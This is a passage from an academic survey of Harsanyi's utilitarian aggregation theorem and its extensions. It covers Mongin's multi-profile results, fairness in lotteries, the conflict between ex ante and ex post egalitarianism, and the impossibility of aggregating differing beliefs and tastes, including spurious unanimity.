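The theorem applies to a single profile, meaning one fixed set of individual preferences, so the weights can change when the preferences do. Society might count Ann twice as much as Bob while she likes jazz, but half as much if she comes to prefer opera. Sen objected that a utilitarian's weights should not depend on the utilities they apply to. We cannot fix this simply by requiring society to treat Ann and Bob alike, because a single profile includes no second case, with their utilities exchanged, to compare with the first.

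Mongin's version uses a rule that turns every profile, meaning a list of people's expected-utility functions, into a social ranking of lotteries that obeys the expected-utility axioms. The rule satisfies Pareto indifference and a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, by which the ranking of two lotteries depends only on people's utilities for those two. If there are at least three outcomes, the rule must use the same weights at every profile, and these are unique up to a common factor. The main step is to show that it doesn't matter which two lotteries are being compared, only what utility numbers people attach to them. The rule therefore amounts to a single ranking of lists of utility numbers, which must be linear because it obeys the expected-utility axioms. Adding anonymity, under which swapping utility functions between people doesn't change the social ranking, makes all the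 weights equal.

The theorem also restricts which comparisons between people society can use. Mongin proves that, given the other conditions, the independence axiom for society's lotteries is equivalent to requiring that the ranking stay the same when we shift the zero of each person's utility scale separately and change the unit of every scale by the same factor. Suppose Ann has a utility of 10 and Bob has 2. If we add 20 to all of Bob's utilities, he has 22, and Ann now has the lower number. Since this change must not affect society's ranking, the ranking can depend on comparisons of gains but not on who is worse off. Somebody who accepts all of Mongin's premises therefore can't also follow John Rawls in giving priority to the worst off.

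The problem returns if the rule may use only people's preferences. Changing the unit of one person's utility leaves her preferences unchanged but can reverse which option has the higher total utility, as in the example of Ann and Cara. So a rule that must give the same answer in either unit can't give positive weight to two people. Mongin shows that Sen's impossibility result carries over to lotteries for this reason. With independence and strong Pareto, only one person can have a positive weight, and that person is a dictator.

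Harsanyi's original theorem avoids this result because it lets us halve Bob's weight when we double his utilities. The zero-one rule does the same across many profiles, but it violates independence. We must either start with comparable utilities or give up independence, as Greaves and Lederman recommend for extended preferences anyway. They see nothing implausible in the single-profile theorem, which they think only describes the form an acceptable rule must take.

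d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) take a middle course in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. They keep people's preferences fixed and vary only the expected-utility functions that represent them. This is enough to state anonymity and derive equal weights, so a theorist doesn't have to say what society would do if Ann liked different music. But she must explain why a particular choice of units for Ann's and Bob's utilities is right, since under anonymity a different choice can reverse the social ranking.

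### When preferences are incomplete

Danan and colleagues generalise the theorem to people who may be unable to compare some lotteries. They represent such a person by a set of utility functions instead of one. She likes $p$ at least as much as $q$ if every function in her set gives $p$ at least as high an expected utility. If some functions give $p$ a higher expected utility and others give $q$ a higher one, she cannot compare the two. Society can also have a set of utility functions.

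Suppose society must like $p$ at least as much as $q$ whenever everybody does. Then, under a technical condition that holds in many cases, each of society's utility functions is a weighted sum of one function from each person's set, with no negative weights. The result is still recognisably utilitarian, but society now has to choose among people's functions as well as their weights.

Pareto indifference alone permits stranger sums, in which one of a person's points of view counts against him. Suppose that Ann's utilities for four outcomes are $1,1,0,0$, and that Bob is torn between $1,0,1,0$ and $-1,0,1,0$. No two different lotteries leave both of them indifferent, so Pareto indifference places no restriction on society's utilities, which could be $4,1,1,0$. Suppose we try to write these as a constant plus a weighted sum of Ann's function and a single function for Bob, which may be any mixture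 of his two. The last three outcomes force both weights to be 1 and the constant to be 0, so the first outcome can be worth at most 2. To reach 4, society has to add Ann's function to twice Bob's first and subtract his second.

Incompleteness can also be useful at the social level. Suppose Ann's and Bob's own preferences are complete, but we doubt that there is one correct exchange rate between them. Society can then use every ratio of weights from 1:2 to 2:1, and prefer one option to another only when it is better at every ratio. If Ann gains 1 and Bob loses 0.4, the change is an improvement at every ratio. If Bob loses 0.7 instead, the change is better at some ratios and worse at others, so society has no preference. This fits Broome's diagnosis, because a society that gives up completeness no longer has to settle every conflict between two people.

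### Without expected utility

The expected-utility axioms have many critics, so it matters how much of Harsanyi's argument depends on them. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) distinguish two results that often share a name. The aggregation theorem assumes no comparisons between people and yields a weighted sum, while what they call the utilitarian theorem assumes such comparisons and yields an unweighted sum. Their earlier paper, *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019), extended the aggregation theorem by dropping two of the expected-utility axioms, and the 2020 paper shows that the utilitarian theorem needs none of them.

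They start from a single ranking of prospects, where a prospect is a list of probabilities for the levels of welfare that one person might have. The same ranking applies to everyone, so it contains the comparisons between people. It may be incomplete, and it may violate independence or continuity. Three conditions, stated informally here, then connect it to society's ranking of lotteries:

- If each person faces the same prospect under two lotteries, the lotteries are equally good.
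- If everyone is certain to end up equally well off, whatever happens, society ranks lotteries by the prospect that everyone shares.
- Exchanging people's places makes no difference, even if the exchange affects only one part of a lottery.

These conditions determine society's whole ranking. Randomly reassigning people to the places in any lottery gives everybody the same prospect, the average of the original ones, and by the third condition this changes nothing of value. By the first condition, the new lottery is as good as one that gives everyone this prospect together, so that they all do well or all do badly. The second condition determines how to rank lotteries of that kind. Society therefore ranks lotteries by their average prospects, which are the prospects of someone with an equal chance of being anybody. The idea behind the impartial observer thus follows from the conditions, without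 any need to imagine being someone else.

If the ranking of prospects obeys expected utility, society maximises expected total utility, as Harsanyi thought. If it doesn't, society may rank options quite differently. Suppose that 0, 0.5 and 1 in the concert example are levels of welfare, and that prospects are ranked by their worst possible result. Sharing the ticket is then better than giving it to either person, as a defender of the worst off would want. This overrules neither Ann nor Bob, because the coin toss is worse for both of them than sharing.

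This social ranking violates strong Pareto. If Ann is certain to have 0, raising Bob from 0.5 to 1 leaves the worst result in the average prospect at 0, so society is indifferent to an improvement for Bob that makes nobody worse off. More generally, McCarthy and colleagues show that, given their three conditions, suitably strong Pareto principles for society are essentially equivalent to independence for the ranking of prospects. A utilitarian doesn't have to assume independence, but one who wants society to respect every individual improvement in people's prospects will end up with something very close to it.

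On all of these rankings, with or without expected utility, giving the ticket to Ann, giving it to Bob and tossing a coin for it are equally good, because each has the same average prospect, an even chance of 1 or 0.

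## Equal chances and equal results

In 1967 Peter Diamond objected that tossing a coin for an indivisible good is better than giving it to Ann, because the toss also gives Bob a chance. In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) describe two patients who need the same kidney equally badly and have waited equally long. It would be equally good for either patient to get it, but many people think the doctor should hold a lottery rather than pick one of them.

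Under Harsanyi's premises, society cannot prefer the lottery. Let $(1,0)$ be the result in which Ann gets the good and $(0,1)$ the result in which Bob does. If society is indifferent between the two, the independence axiom implies that a coin toss between them is exactly as good as either.

Some reasons for holding lotteries are compatible with this. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, quote the judge who tried Holmes, a seaman who helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat in 1841. The judge thought that the crew should have drawn lots, partly because nothing else guards against partiality. But that protection is unnecessary when everyone knows that the decision-maker is impartial. Diamond's objection requires the stronger view that, when people can't share a good, giving them equal chances of it is valuable in itself. Eyal, in *Against Fair Chances*,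 denies that equalising people's prospects has any value of its own.

### Putting fairness into the outcome

John Broome replies that our description of the outcomes is incomplete. On his theory, fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, and a lottery can substitute for satisfying them when the good is indivisible, as Sharadin explains in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*. Going without the good after an even chance is then a different outcome from going without it after no chance. If fair treatment is worth 0.1 to the loser, the toss leads to $(1,0.1)$ or $(0.1,1)$, and both are better than $(1,0)$. Society can therefore prefer the toss without violating independence or giving up Harsanyi's sum.

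Bradley and Stefánsson accept that outcomes need careful description, but they point out that this leaves open how to redescribe them and whether we can do so without contradiction. One difficulty is that expected-utility theory ranks every lottery over outcomes, including impossible ones, such as a lottery in which Bob is certain to go without after having an even chance. Another is that if we may redescribe outcomes freely, we can make almost any preference fit the axiom, so we need a rule about which differences count.

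Their own proposal, chance-sensitive utility theory, lets the value of an outcome depend on its chance. It can explain Diamond's preference, though they concede that it may be too permissive without further constraints. They also show that a chance isn't always a benefit. Suppose Ann and Bob dislike risk so much that each values an even chance of a kidney a quarter as much as a kidney. The lottery then produces half as much total value as giving the kidney to either of them. More generally, if Ann and Bob have the same attitude to risk, a society that respects ex ante Pareto prefers the lottery exactly when it is more averse to inequality than they are to risk.

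### Replacing the independence axiom

Epstein and Segal keep the outcomes as they are and replace independence with two conditions. The first, which is weaker than independence, requires that if society is indifferent between two lotteries, it is also indifferent between mixing them 1/3 to 2/3 and mixing them 2/3 to 1/3. The second, which contradicts independence, requires that if society is indifferent between two lotteries but some people prefer one and others prefer the other, society strictly prefers an even coin toss between the lotteries to either one. Together with strong Pareto and continuity, these conditions hold exactly when society ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities that rises with each person's utility and favours balance between them. For two people with positive utilities, one example is the product of their expected utilities. If having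 the good is worth 2 and going without is worth 1, giving it to Ann scores $2\times1=2$ and tossing a coin scores $1.5\times1.5=2.25$.

Harsanyi objected that under any such rule, society should keep tossing the coin forever. If Ann wins the toss, handing over the good now scores 2 and tossing again scores 2.25, so society should toss again, and the same is true after every later toss. Epstein and Segal answer that society should remember the first toss, since Bob has already had his chance. Its ranking after the toss must depend partly on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

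They give an example that shows what this involves. Ann and Bob both need a cure worth 10, and society also has two units of money to distribute. A person's first unit is worth 2 and her second is worth 1. The best plan is to toss a coin for the cure and give each person one unit, which gives both an expected utility of 7 and a product of 49. Suppose Ann wins. Keeping to the plan gives utilities of 12 and 2, with a product of 24, but giving Bob all the money gives 10 and 3, with a product of 30. A society that kept using the product would now break its plan. To keep to it, society must switch to

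$$u_A u_B+12u_A+2u_B,$$

which scores the original plan at 172 and the alternative at 156. Ann's utility gets the larger extra weight because she would have done worse had she lost, and Bob's gets the smaller one because he would have done better had he won. It would be hard to explain to Bob that he counts for less now because of a cure he didn't get.

The weights also depend on when we start counting. Harsanyi asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery produced by nature". Epstein and Segal reply that nature's lottery may already have given people their fair chance, in which case another lottery could make things worse. Their theorem doesn't determine when the counting should begin or what the weights should be at that point.

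### When everyone prefers the gamble

A society that looks only at people's expectations can also end up with results that it dislikes. Take the earlier choice between tossing a coin for the good and accepting a utility of 0.49 each, and consider three conditions:

- Ex ante Pareto: if one option gives everyone a higher expected utility, society prefers it.
- Statewise dominance: if society prefers the result of one option to the result of another however the uncertainty turns out, it prefers that option.
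- Aversion to unequal results: when there is no risk, society prefers $(0.49,0.49)$ to $(1,0)$ and to $(0,1)$.

No ranking satisfies all three. The toss gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, so by ex ante Pareto society prefers it to 0.49 each. But the toss results in $(1,0)$ if the coin lands heads and $(0,1)$ if it lands tails, and society prefers $(0.49,0.49)$ to both. By dominance, society therefore prefers 0.49 each to the toss, which contradicts the first preference. The same proof works with 0.499 or any other number below 0.5, so even a slight aversion to inequality causes the conflict. Harsanyi assumed that society obeys the expected-utility axioms, but this proof uses only dominance in their place.

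We can compare the main positions using a simple measure of how good an unequal distribution is. We take the square root of each utility, average the roots and square the result. This gives 0.25 for $(1,0)$, so that distribution is as good as one in which everyone has 0.25. In the table, "equal expectations" applies this formula to people's expected utilities, while "equal results" applies it to each possible result and then takes the expected value.

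| Option | Utilitarian average | Equal expectations | Equal results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the good | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A coin decides who gets it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A coin decides whether both get it or neither does | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each gets 0.49 for certain | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Utilitarians give up aversion to unequal results, since they care only about the total.

Defenders of equal expectations, such as Diamond, and Epstein and Segal, give up dominance. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, illustrates the problem with a climate change that will either help the extreme latitudes and hurt the low ones, or do the reverse. Either way, the distribution of well-being ends up much worse than before. But if nobody knows which will happen, everyone's expected utility may be as high as it was, and defenders of equal expectations then have to call the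 change harmless even though they know it will be a disaster.

Defenders of equal results, such as Adler and Sanchirico (2006) in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, give up ex ante Pareto. How much of it they give up depends on the formula. If society averages the square roots of utilities, it prefers 0.36 for everyone (which scores 0.6) to an even chance that everyone gets 1 or everyone gets 0 (which scores 0.5). It then overrules a unanimous preference for the gamble, even though neither option could produce inequality. Squaring the average, as in the table, avoids this because the gamble then scores 0.5 and the sure result 0.36. Fleurbaey proves that this kind of rule is essentially the only one that satisfies dominance and respects unanimity both when there is no risk and when everyone shares the same risk.

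### Deciding as one would with full information

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) argues that society should sometimes overrule people who all want to gamble. Its example is Adam and Bill, two children who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. One medicine would leave both with considerably impaired sight, at a utility of 0.8. A second, riskier medicine would leave one child with perfect sight, at 1, and the other with a severe impairment, at 0.65, and each child is equally likely to get the better result. The risky medicine gives each child a higher expected utility, 0.825.

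Suppose that Teresa cares enough about the worse off that she would choose the equal medicine, which gives each child 0.8, if she knew which child would do badly on the risky one. She doesn't know, but she would make the same choice whether it was Adam or Bill, so Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that she should make it now. Guardians who favour the risky medicine do so only because they don't know what will happen to their own child, and one of them would object once they knew.

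The argument doesn't apply to every gamble. If Adam were the only patient, Teresa would choose the risky medicine if she knew he would be lucky and the safe one if she knew he wouldn't. Since she doesn't know whether he will be lucky, she can't infer what she would choose with full information, so she has no reason to depart from his expected interests. The same is true if both children are certain to have the same result.

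The argument also will not persuade a utilitarian, who would choose the risky medicine even with full information because its total is 1.65 rather than 1.6. It assumes an aversion to unequal results and shows that someone with that aversion who cares only about how well people end up should not defer to ex ante Pareto.

Teresa might also care about fair chances. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, like Broome, include these in the outcomes. With full information, she would then compare two considerable impairments with one case of perfect sight and one severe impairment that came after a fair chance of perfect sight. She might reasonably prefer either. Full information therefore rules out the risky medicine only if fair chances matter too little to make up for the unequal result.

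Another objection appeals to autonomy. If Adam and Bill were adults and both asked for the risky medicine, refusing would seem disrespectful. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that deferring to uninformed preferences may not promote autonomy, and that autonomy covers only choices people have a right to make, while the medicine belongs to Teresa. This reply is less convincing for somebody who acts on people's behalf. In 2009, an American task force advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits, although screening would have prevented some early deaths. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that doctors shouldn't advise a woman to act against her expected interests. But they think that public officials also have a duty of distributive justice, and could have reason to move resources from other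 services until screening was no longer a net burden.

It is also unclear what ex ante Pareto requires. Mahtani argues in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* that its definition is incomplete, because whether an option is better for everyone can depend on how we describe people. The coin toss is better for Ann and for Bob than 0.49 each, but if we call the same two people "the winner" and "the loser", it is worse for the loser. On the reading Mahtani finds more promising, an option has to be better for everyone under every such description. Ex ante Pareto then doesn't favour the toss, and the contradiction above disappears, but the principle also applies to far fewer choices.

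### Risks that affect only some people

Fleurbaey raises a more serious problem for his own rule: whether one person should take a gamble can depend on how well off someone else is, even if the gamble doesn't affect that other person. Suppose that Ann and Bob both have a utility of 2, and that Ann can gamble on an even chance of 4.2 or 0.2, which would raise her expected utility to 2.2. With the square-root formula, the two possible results score about 3.0 and 0.87, an average of 1.93, so the rule ranks the gamble below staying at 2. If Bob's utility were 0, however, the gamble would score 0.55 and staying put 0.5, so the rule would rank the gamble higher.

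The dead are the people least affected by today's risks, but under this rule, whether the living should accept some risk may depend on how well the ancient Romans lived. If we leave past people out, our evaluation of the same plan could change as people die, which Fleurbaey considers a deep failure of rationality.

He also proves that no other formula solves the problem. Suppose society defers to a group whenever its members all face the same risk, they all prefer it, and everyone else is unaffected and faces no risk. Let $\varepsilon$ be a very small positive number, and compare three options, with Ann's utility first:

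- Ann gambles alone: $(4+\varepsilon,2)$ or $(\varepsilon,2)$, with equal probability.
- Nobody gambles: $(2,2)$.
- Both gamble together: $(3-\varepsilon,3-\varepsilon)$ or $(1-\varepsilon,1-\varepsilon)$, on the same coin toss.

Society prefers Ann's gamble to no gamble, because Ann does and Bob is unaffected. It prefers no gamble to the shared gamble, because both people do. By transitivity, it prefers Ann's gamble to the shared one. But whichever way the coin lands, the shared gamble leads to an equal distribution with almost the same total as Ann's gamble. A society averse to inequality prefers the equal distribution in both cases, so by dominance it prefers the shared gamble, which is a contradiction.

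The full-information argument does not help here, because a fully informed Ann would want the gamble if she were going to win and refuse it otherwise. Fleurbaey shows that a society which keeps dominance and this limited deference must essentially follow a weighted sum of expected utilities. This is close to Harsanyi's conclusion but rests on much weaker premises.

An egalitarian can limit conflicts with unanimous preferences by weighting utilities according to people's rank in each result, with the most weight on the worst off. Fleurbaey proves that such rules respect unanimous preferences whenever the risks can't change who is better off than whom. The proof covers Ann's gamble when Bob has 0, but not when he has 2, since she could then end up above or below him.

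### Mixed rules

Many people would say that the best option in the table is for Ann and Bob to share the same fate, the next best is to toss a coin for the good, and the worst is to give it to Ann outright. None of the three positions gives this ranking, because utilitarians rank the options equally, defenders of equal expectations see no difference between the first two, and defenders of equal results see none between the last two. Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler used a similar example in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (1997) and suggested averaging the two egalitarian measures. With equal weights, the options score 0.5, 0.375 and 0.25, which matches the intuitive ranking.

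Gajdos and Maurin (2004), in *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities*, give this approach a foundation. They study how society should rank uncertain incomes, and require society to prefer one option to another if the first is at least as good for each person beforehand and in each possible result afterwards, and strictly better in at least one of these respects. Together with a few standard conditions, such as indifference to the scale of incomes, this requirement implies that society's evaluation lies strictly between the two egalitarian measures whenever they differ.

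Fleurbaey objects that averages of this kind combine the drawbacks of both measures. The equal-weight average violates ex ante Pareto because it ranks 0.49 each above the coin toss, although Ann and Bob both prefer the toss. It also violates dominance because it ranks the toss above 0.3 each, although 0.3 each is better whichever way the coin lands. Changing the weights doesn't remove this problem unless one of them is zero.

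Mixed rules seem to describe some people's preferences. Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, models a person who cares about her own payoff, equal chances and equal results, with a single number for the relative importance of the last two. He cites an experiment in which 60 people could receive one euro, donate it to the Red Cross or let an even lottery decide, and a quarter of them chose the lottery. Someone who maximises the expected value of the results would choose the lottery only if she were indifferent between keeping the euro and donating it. Some of the people who chose it may have been indifferent, so the experiment is only suggestive.

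Computer scientists who study fair division have tried combining an exact guarantee about chances with a weaker one about results, an approach that *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) calls "best of both worlds". To divide several items, for example, they look for a lottery in which nobody prefers another person's chances and, whatever the outcome, any envy would disappear if one item were removed from the envied person's share. This can prevent very lopsided results when there are many items. With a single kidney, the guarantee about results adds nothing, because removing the kidney from the winner's share leaves nothing to envy.

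## When people disagree about probabilities

Every gamble so far has had agreed odds, such as those of a fair coin, but most public decisions don't. A government that builds flood defences or cuts carbon emissions acts on probabilities that its citizens, and often its experts, dispute. When people disagree about probabilities as well as outcomes, ex ante Pareto conflicts with the rest of Harsanyi's assumptions. The principle may still look reasonable, since it only requires society to follow people when they all agree on what to do.

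To see why, we need a model in which each person has her own probabilities. The standard one goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage (1954). A state is one way in which the uncertainty might turn out, such as rain or no rain. An act assigns an outcome to each state. Holding a picnic, for example, is an act that leads to a soaking in one state and a pleasant afternoon in the other. Person $i$ has subjective expected utility preferences if there are probabilities $p_i(s)$ for the states and a utility function $u_i$ for the outcomes such that she ranks every act $f$ by

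$$U_i(f)=\sum_s p_i(s)\,u_i(f(s)).$$

We can find Ann's probabilities by offering her bets. If she is indifferent between a bet that wins her a prize if it rains and a lottery that gives her the same prize with a known probability of 0.7, then her probability of rain is 0.7. This method assumes that she values the prize equally whether or not it rains. It also treats lotteries with known odds as possible outcomes of acts, as we will do throughout.

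### One society, two forecasts

Suppose Ann's probability of rain is 0.7 and Bob's is 0.4. Only Ann cares about a certain book, and only Bob cares about a certain mug. Society has subjective expected utility preferences of its own and obeys strong Pareto.

Ann can have the book if it rains, or enter a lottery that gives her the book with probability 0.6. She prefers the bet on rain and Bob doesn't care which she gets, so society must prefer the bet too. This requires society's probability of rain to be above 0.6. Bob can have the mug if it rains, or enter a lottery that gives him the mug with probability 0.5. He prefers the lottery and Ann doesn't care which he gets, so society must prefer the lottery too. But this requires society's probability of rain to be below 0.5, so society can't have both preferences.

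The general theorem needs a diversity assumption: for each person $i$, there are outcomes $x^i$ and $y^i$ such that $i$ prefers $x^i$ to $y^i$ and everyone else is indifferent between them. It also assumes that everyone has subjective expected utility preferences, that society does too and isn't indifferent between all outcomes, and that society likes one act at least as much as another whenever everyone does.

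1. Consider acts that have the same outcome in every state. Beliefs make no difference to these, so Harsanyi's theorem applies, and society's utility function $u_0$ is a weighted sum of people's utility functions plus a constant. No weight is negative and at least one is positive.
2. Take a person $i$ with a positive weight and any event $E$. Compare a bet that gives $x^i$ if $E$ happens and $y^i$ otherwise with a lottery that gives $x^i$ with probability $p_i(E)$ and $y^i$ otherwise. Person $i$ is indifferent because the odds are the same by her lights. The others are indifferent because they don't care which outcome occurs. So society is indifferent.
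3. Since $i$ has a positive weight, society prefers $x^i$ to $y^i$. It can therefore be indifferent between the bet and the lottery only if $p_0(E)=p_i(E)$. As $E$ was any event, society holds all of $i$'s probabilities.
4. Society can't hold two different sets of probabilities at once, so everyone with a positive weight has the same beliefs.

If no two people have the same beliefs, only one person has a positive weight, and society's preferences are hers. Strong Pareto requires a positive weight for everyone, so society can satisfy it only if everyone has the same beliefs. If Ann is the dictator, for example, society is indifferent about who gets the mug because she is, but strong Pareto requires society to share Bob's preference.

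Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser discovered a version of this problem in 1979. As *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) explains, their theorem is about choices rather than rankings. Society must choose acts that maximise expected utility, using a belief that depends only on people's beliefs and a utility function that depends only on their utility functions. They proved that if society also never chooses an act when everyone prefers another, then one person can dictate its belief. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish found the two-person version of the problem for rankings in 1989, and Philippe Mongin proved theorems for larger groups in 1995 and 1998.

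In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin shows that the theorem applies to two people whenever their probabilities differ at all and their utilities are neither equivalent nor exactly opposed. Disagreement about only probabilities or only utilities is harmless. If people share the same probabilities, society can add up their utilities, as Harsanyi proposed. If they share the same utilities, society can average their probabilities. This gives an average of their expected utilities, which respects any unanimous preference.

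### Weights that depend on the weather

Society could add up everyone's expected utility, with each person using her own probabilities. That sum respects ex ante Pareto even when beliefs and tastes both differ, but it wrongly gives a person's utility more weight in the states she considers more likely. Ann's utility gets a weight of 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it is dry, while Bob's gets 0.4 and 0.6. If it rains and there is one dry coat, society then favours Ann because she thought rain was more likely than Bob did.

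Such a society doesn't have subjective expected utility preferences in the sense above, because its utility for an outcome depends on the state. Savage's critics have good reasons for allowing some dependence of this kind. For instance, money may be worth less to a man in the state in which he dies. But if utilities may depend on the state without restriction, we can no longer work out people's beliefs from their choices. Doubling Ann's utilities in the rain has the same effect on her choices as doubling the odds she gives to rain. Mongin therefore finds this solution to the paradox unsatisfactory, because it leaves people's probabilities undetermined.

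He also tests a middle course, due to Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind. They infer a person's beliefs by comparing her actual preferences with those she would have if she held specified probabilities. If society respects unanimity in both the actual and the hypothetical preferences, the impossibility returns, but only for states in which people's tastes are diverse enough. Mongin imagines two holidaymakers. In good weather, one cares only about whether they climb or canoe, and the other only about whether they picnic or swim. In bad weather, neither cares which of these they do. If there are several kinds of good weather, society has to adopt one holidaymaker's view of the relative odds of each kind, but the pair's preferences about these activities don't restrict its beliefs about bad weather.

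Giving up expected utility doesn't help either. Suppose Ann and Bob both think that the probability of rain could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and each judges an act by its lowest expected utility over that range. One policy gives Ann a utility of 1 if it rains and Bob 0, and the reverse if it doesn't. Each values this policy at 0.2, so both would rather have 0.3 for certain, although that reduces their total from 1 to 0.6 whether or not it rains. A society that maximises the total in each state must overrule them, even though they have identical beliefs. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, proves that the conflict is general. For a wide class of preferences that includes Ann's and Bob's, and with tastes as diverse as before, society can satisfy strong Pareto and statewise dominance only if everyone maximises subjective expected utility with the same probabilities.

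### Spurious unanimity

Many theorists have concluded that the fault lies with ex ante Pareto. The best-known example against it comes from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, and either can still back down. One will win and the other will die. Their utilities are as follows:

| Outcome | First gentleman | Second gentleman |
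|---|---|---|
| The first wins | 1 | −5 |
| No duel | 0 | 0 |
| The second wins | −5 | 1 |

A man with these utilities wants to fight only if he puts his chance of winning above five sixths. Each man is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win, so his expected utility from the duel is at least $0.85\times1-0.15\times5=0.1$. Both therefore prefer fighting to staying in bed, and ex ante Pareto requires society to prefer the duel too.

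The two men's chances of winning the duel must add up to 100 per cent, so at least one of them is badly overconfident. If they agreed on the odds, at least one would back down. A society that weighs the two men equally would also reject the duel at any odds, because the total utility is $-4$ whoever wins. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, but they don't claim that society should stop it. They note a similar example by Howard Raiffa, in which experts all recommend one option even though their average probabilities and average utilities favour another. Raiffa thought that the decision-maker should go by the averages.

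The name for such cases, spurious unanimity, comes from a lecture that Mongin gave in 1997 and published much later. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) describes a poor country with old traditions and a fast-growing neighbour across the river. An international organisation offers to pay for a bridge, and everybody in the country wants it. Some people want the old way of life to disappear, and expect the bridge to bring so many goods and visitors that it will. The rest treasure the old way of life, and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience.

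A line of algebra explains how the disagreements cancel. Let act $a$ lead to outcome $c$ if event $E$ happens and to $c'$ otherwise, and let act $b$ do the reverse. Then

$$U_i(a)-U_i(b)=\big(2p_i(E)-1\big)\big(u_i(c)-u_i(c')\big).$$

The product is positive for someone who thinks $E$ likely and prefers $c$, because both factors are positive. It is also positive for someone who thinks $E$ unlikely and prefers $c'$, because both factors are negative. Both people therefore prefer $a$, although they disagree about how likely $E$ is and whether $c$ is better than $c'$, the only two things that matter to the choice. In Savage's framework, where one can divide events as finely as one likes, such cases exist whenever two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

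Mongin argues that agreement of this kind isn't binding. An observer who ranks one option above another on society's behalf should have a reason for doing so. People's preference for an option isn't itself a reason, since they may prefer it out of taste or without having thought about the consequences. So the observer has to look at the reasons for their preferences. If these conflict, she can't adopt all of them, and the Pareto principle doesn't tell her how to choose. She doesn't have to oppose the bridge, but she does have to decide what it will do and whether that would be good, which unanimity was supposed to make unnecessary.

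The argument is convincing when the reasons are beliefs about facts, because the people of this country can't all be right about the bridge. Mongin also applies it to cases without uncertainty, where it seems to dismiss too many agreements. Suppose the bridge will certainly end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics welcome the first effect enough to put up with the second, and sentimentalists welcome the second enough to put up with the first. Mongin thinks their agreement still carries no weight. But in most political compromises, each side likewise accepts something it dislikes to get something it wants. Nobody here has made a mistake, and both groups will still be glad of the bridge after it opens, whereas at least one of the duellists will not be glad of the duel.

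Agreement can mislead an observer even when people's reasons match. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn and put it back, without seeing the other's draw. Suppose a tenth of the balls are white. Someone who draws a white ball gives a probability of only 0.1 to the total number of white balls drawn being even, because it is even only if the other person also drew a white ball. If both people report this probability, the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. She should therefore reject the belief they share, but she can work this out only from their reports. People's opinions can thus be valuable evidence even when society shouldn't adopt them.

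### Letting people choose for themselves

It is somewhat high-handed to question a unanimous preference because people's reasons for it differ. If every citizen of a country wants a bridge, it is hard to see why an outsider should ask whether their reasons match. On one common reading, the Pareto principle expresses democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate because they come from the people. Mongin replies that this confuses preferring something with deciding on it. Voters might unanimously elect a president for tactical reasons even though some of them prefer another candidate. The election is then legitimate, but the Pareto principle doesn't apply to it because the voters' preferences differ. He is surely right about the distinction, but if the citizens all vote for the bridge in a referendum, the organisation may still have to respect the result, whatever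 it thinks of their reasons.

Another reading appeals to consumer sovereignty, roughly the view that each person is the judge of what is good for her. Mongin answers that people can prefer what is bad for them, as smokers do. Defenders of the preference-satisfaction theory will not accept this as it stands, but they count only well-informed preferences, and it isn't clear that a man who badly overestimates his chance of surviving a duel has a well-informed preference for fighting.

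The case for deference is much stronger when a choice affects only one person. If Ann wants to bet her own book on rain, and nobody else cares what happens to it, then no conflicting reasons have cancelled out. Yet the impossibility proof used only bets like this, together with agreement about sure outcomes. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, makes this explicit with an axiom called Liberalism, based on an idea of Amartya Sen's. It requires society to accept a person's ranking of any acts that matter to her alone, such as which colour of shirt she wears. So disregarding agreement in cases like the duel doesn't remove the problem, because a society that defers to Ann about her book and to Bob about his mug already needs two probabilities of rain.

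A government can keep most of the deference by separating what it permits from what it judges best. It can let Ann carry an umbrella and let Bob leave his at home without holding that both are acting on the correct forecast. This respects their choices, and the government can still use a single probability to rank what would be best for them. The approach doesn't help when officials have to act on people's behalf, as with a bridge or a vaccine, because somebody then has to pick the forecast.

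### When beliefs are imprecise

The theorem assumes that everyone can put an exact number on every event. Few people can, and vaguer beliefs might be easier to reconcile. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) represents person $i$'s imprecise belief by the set $P_i$ of probability distributions she finds plausible, just as the earlier theorem on incomplete preferences used a set of utility functions. Again, she likes one act at least as much as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set.

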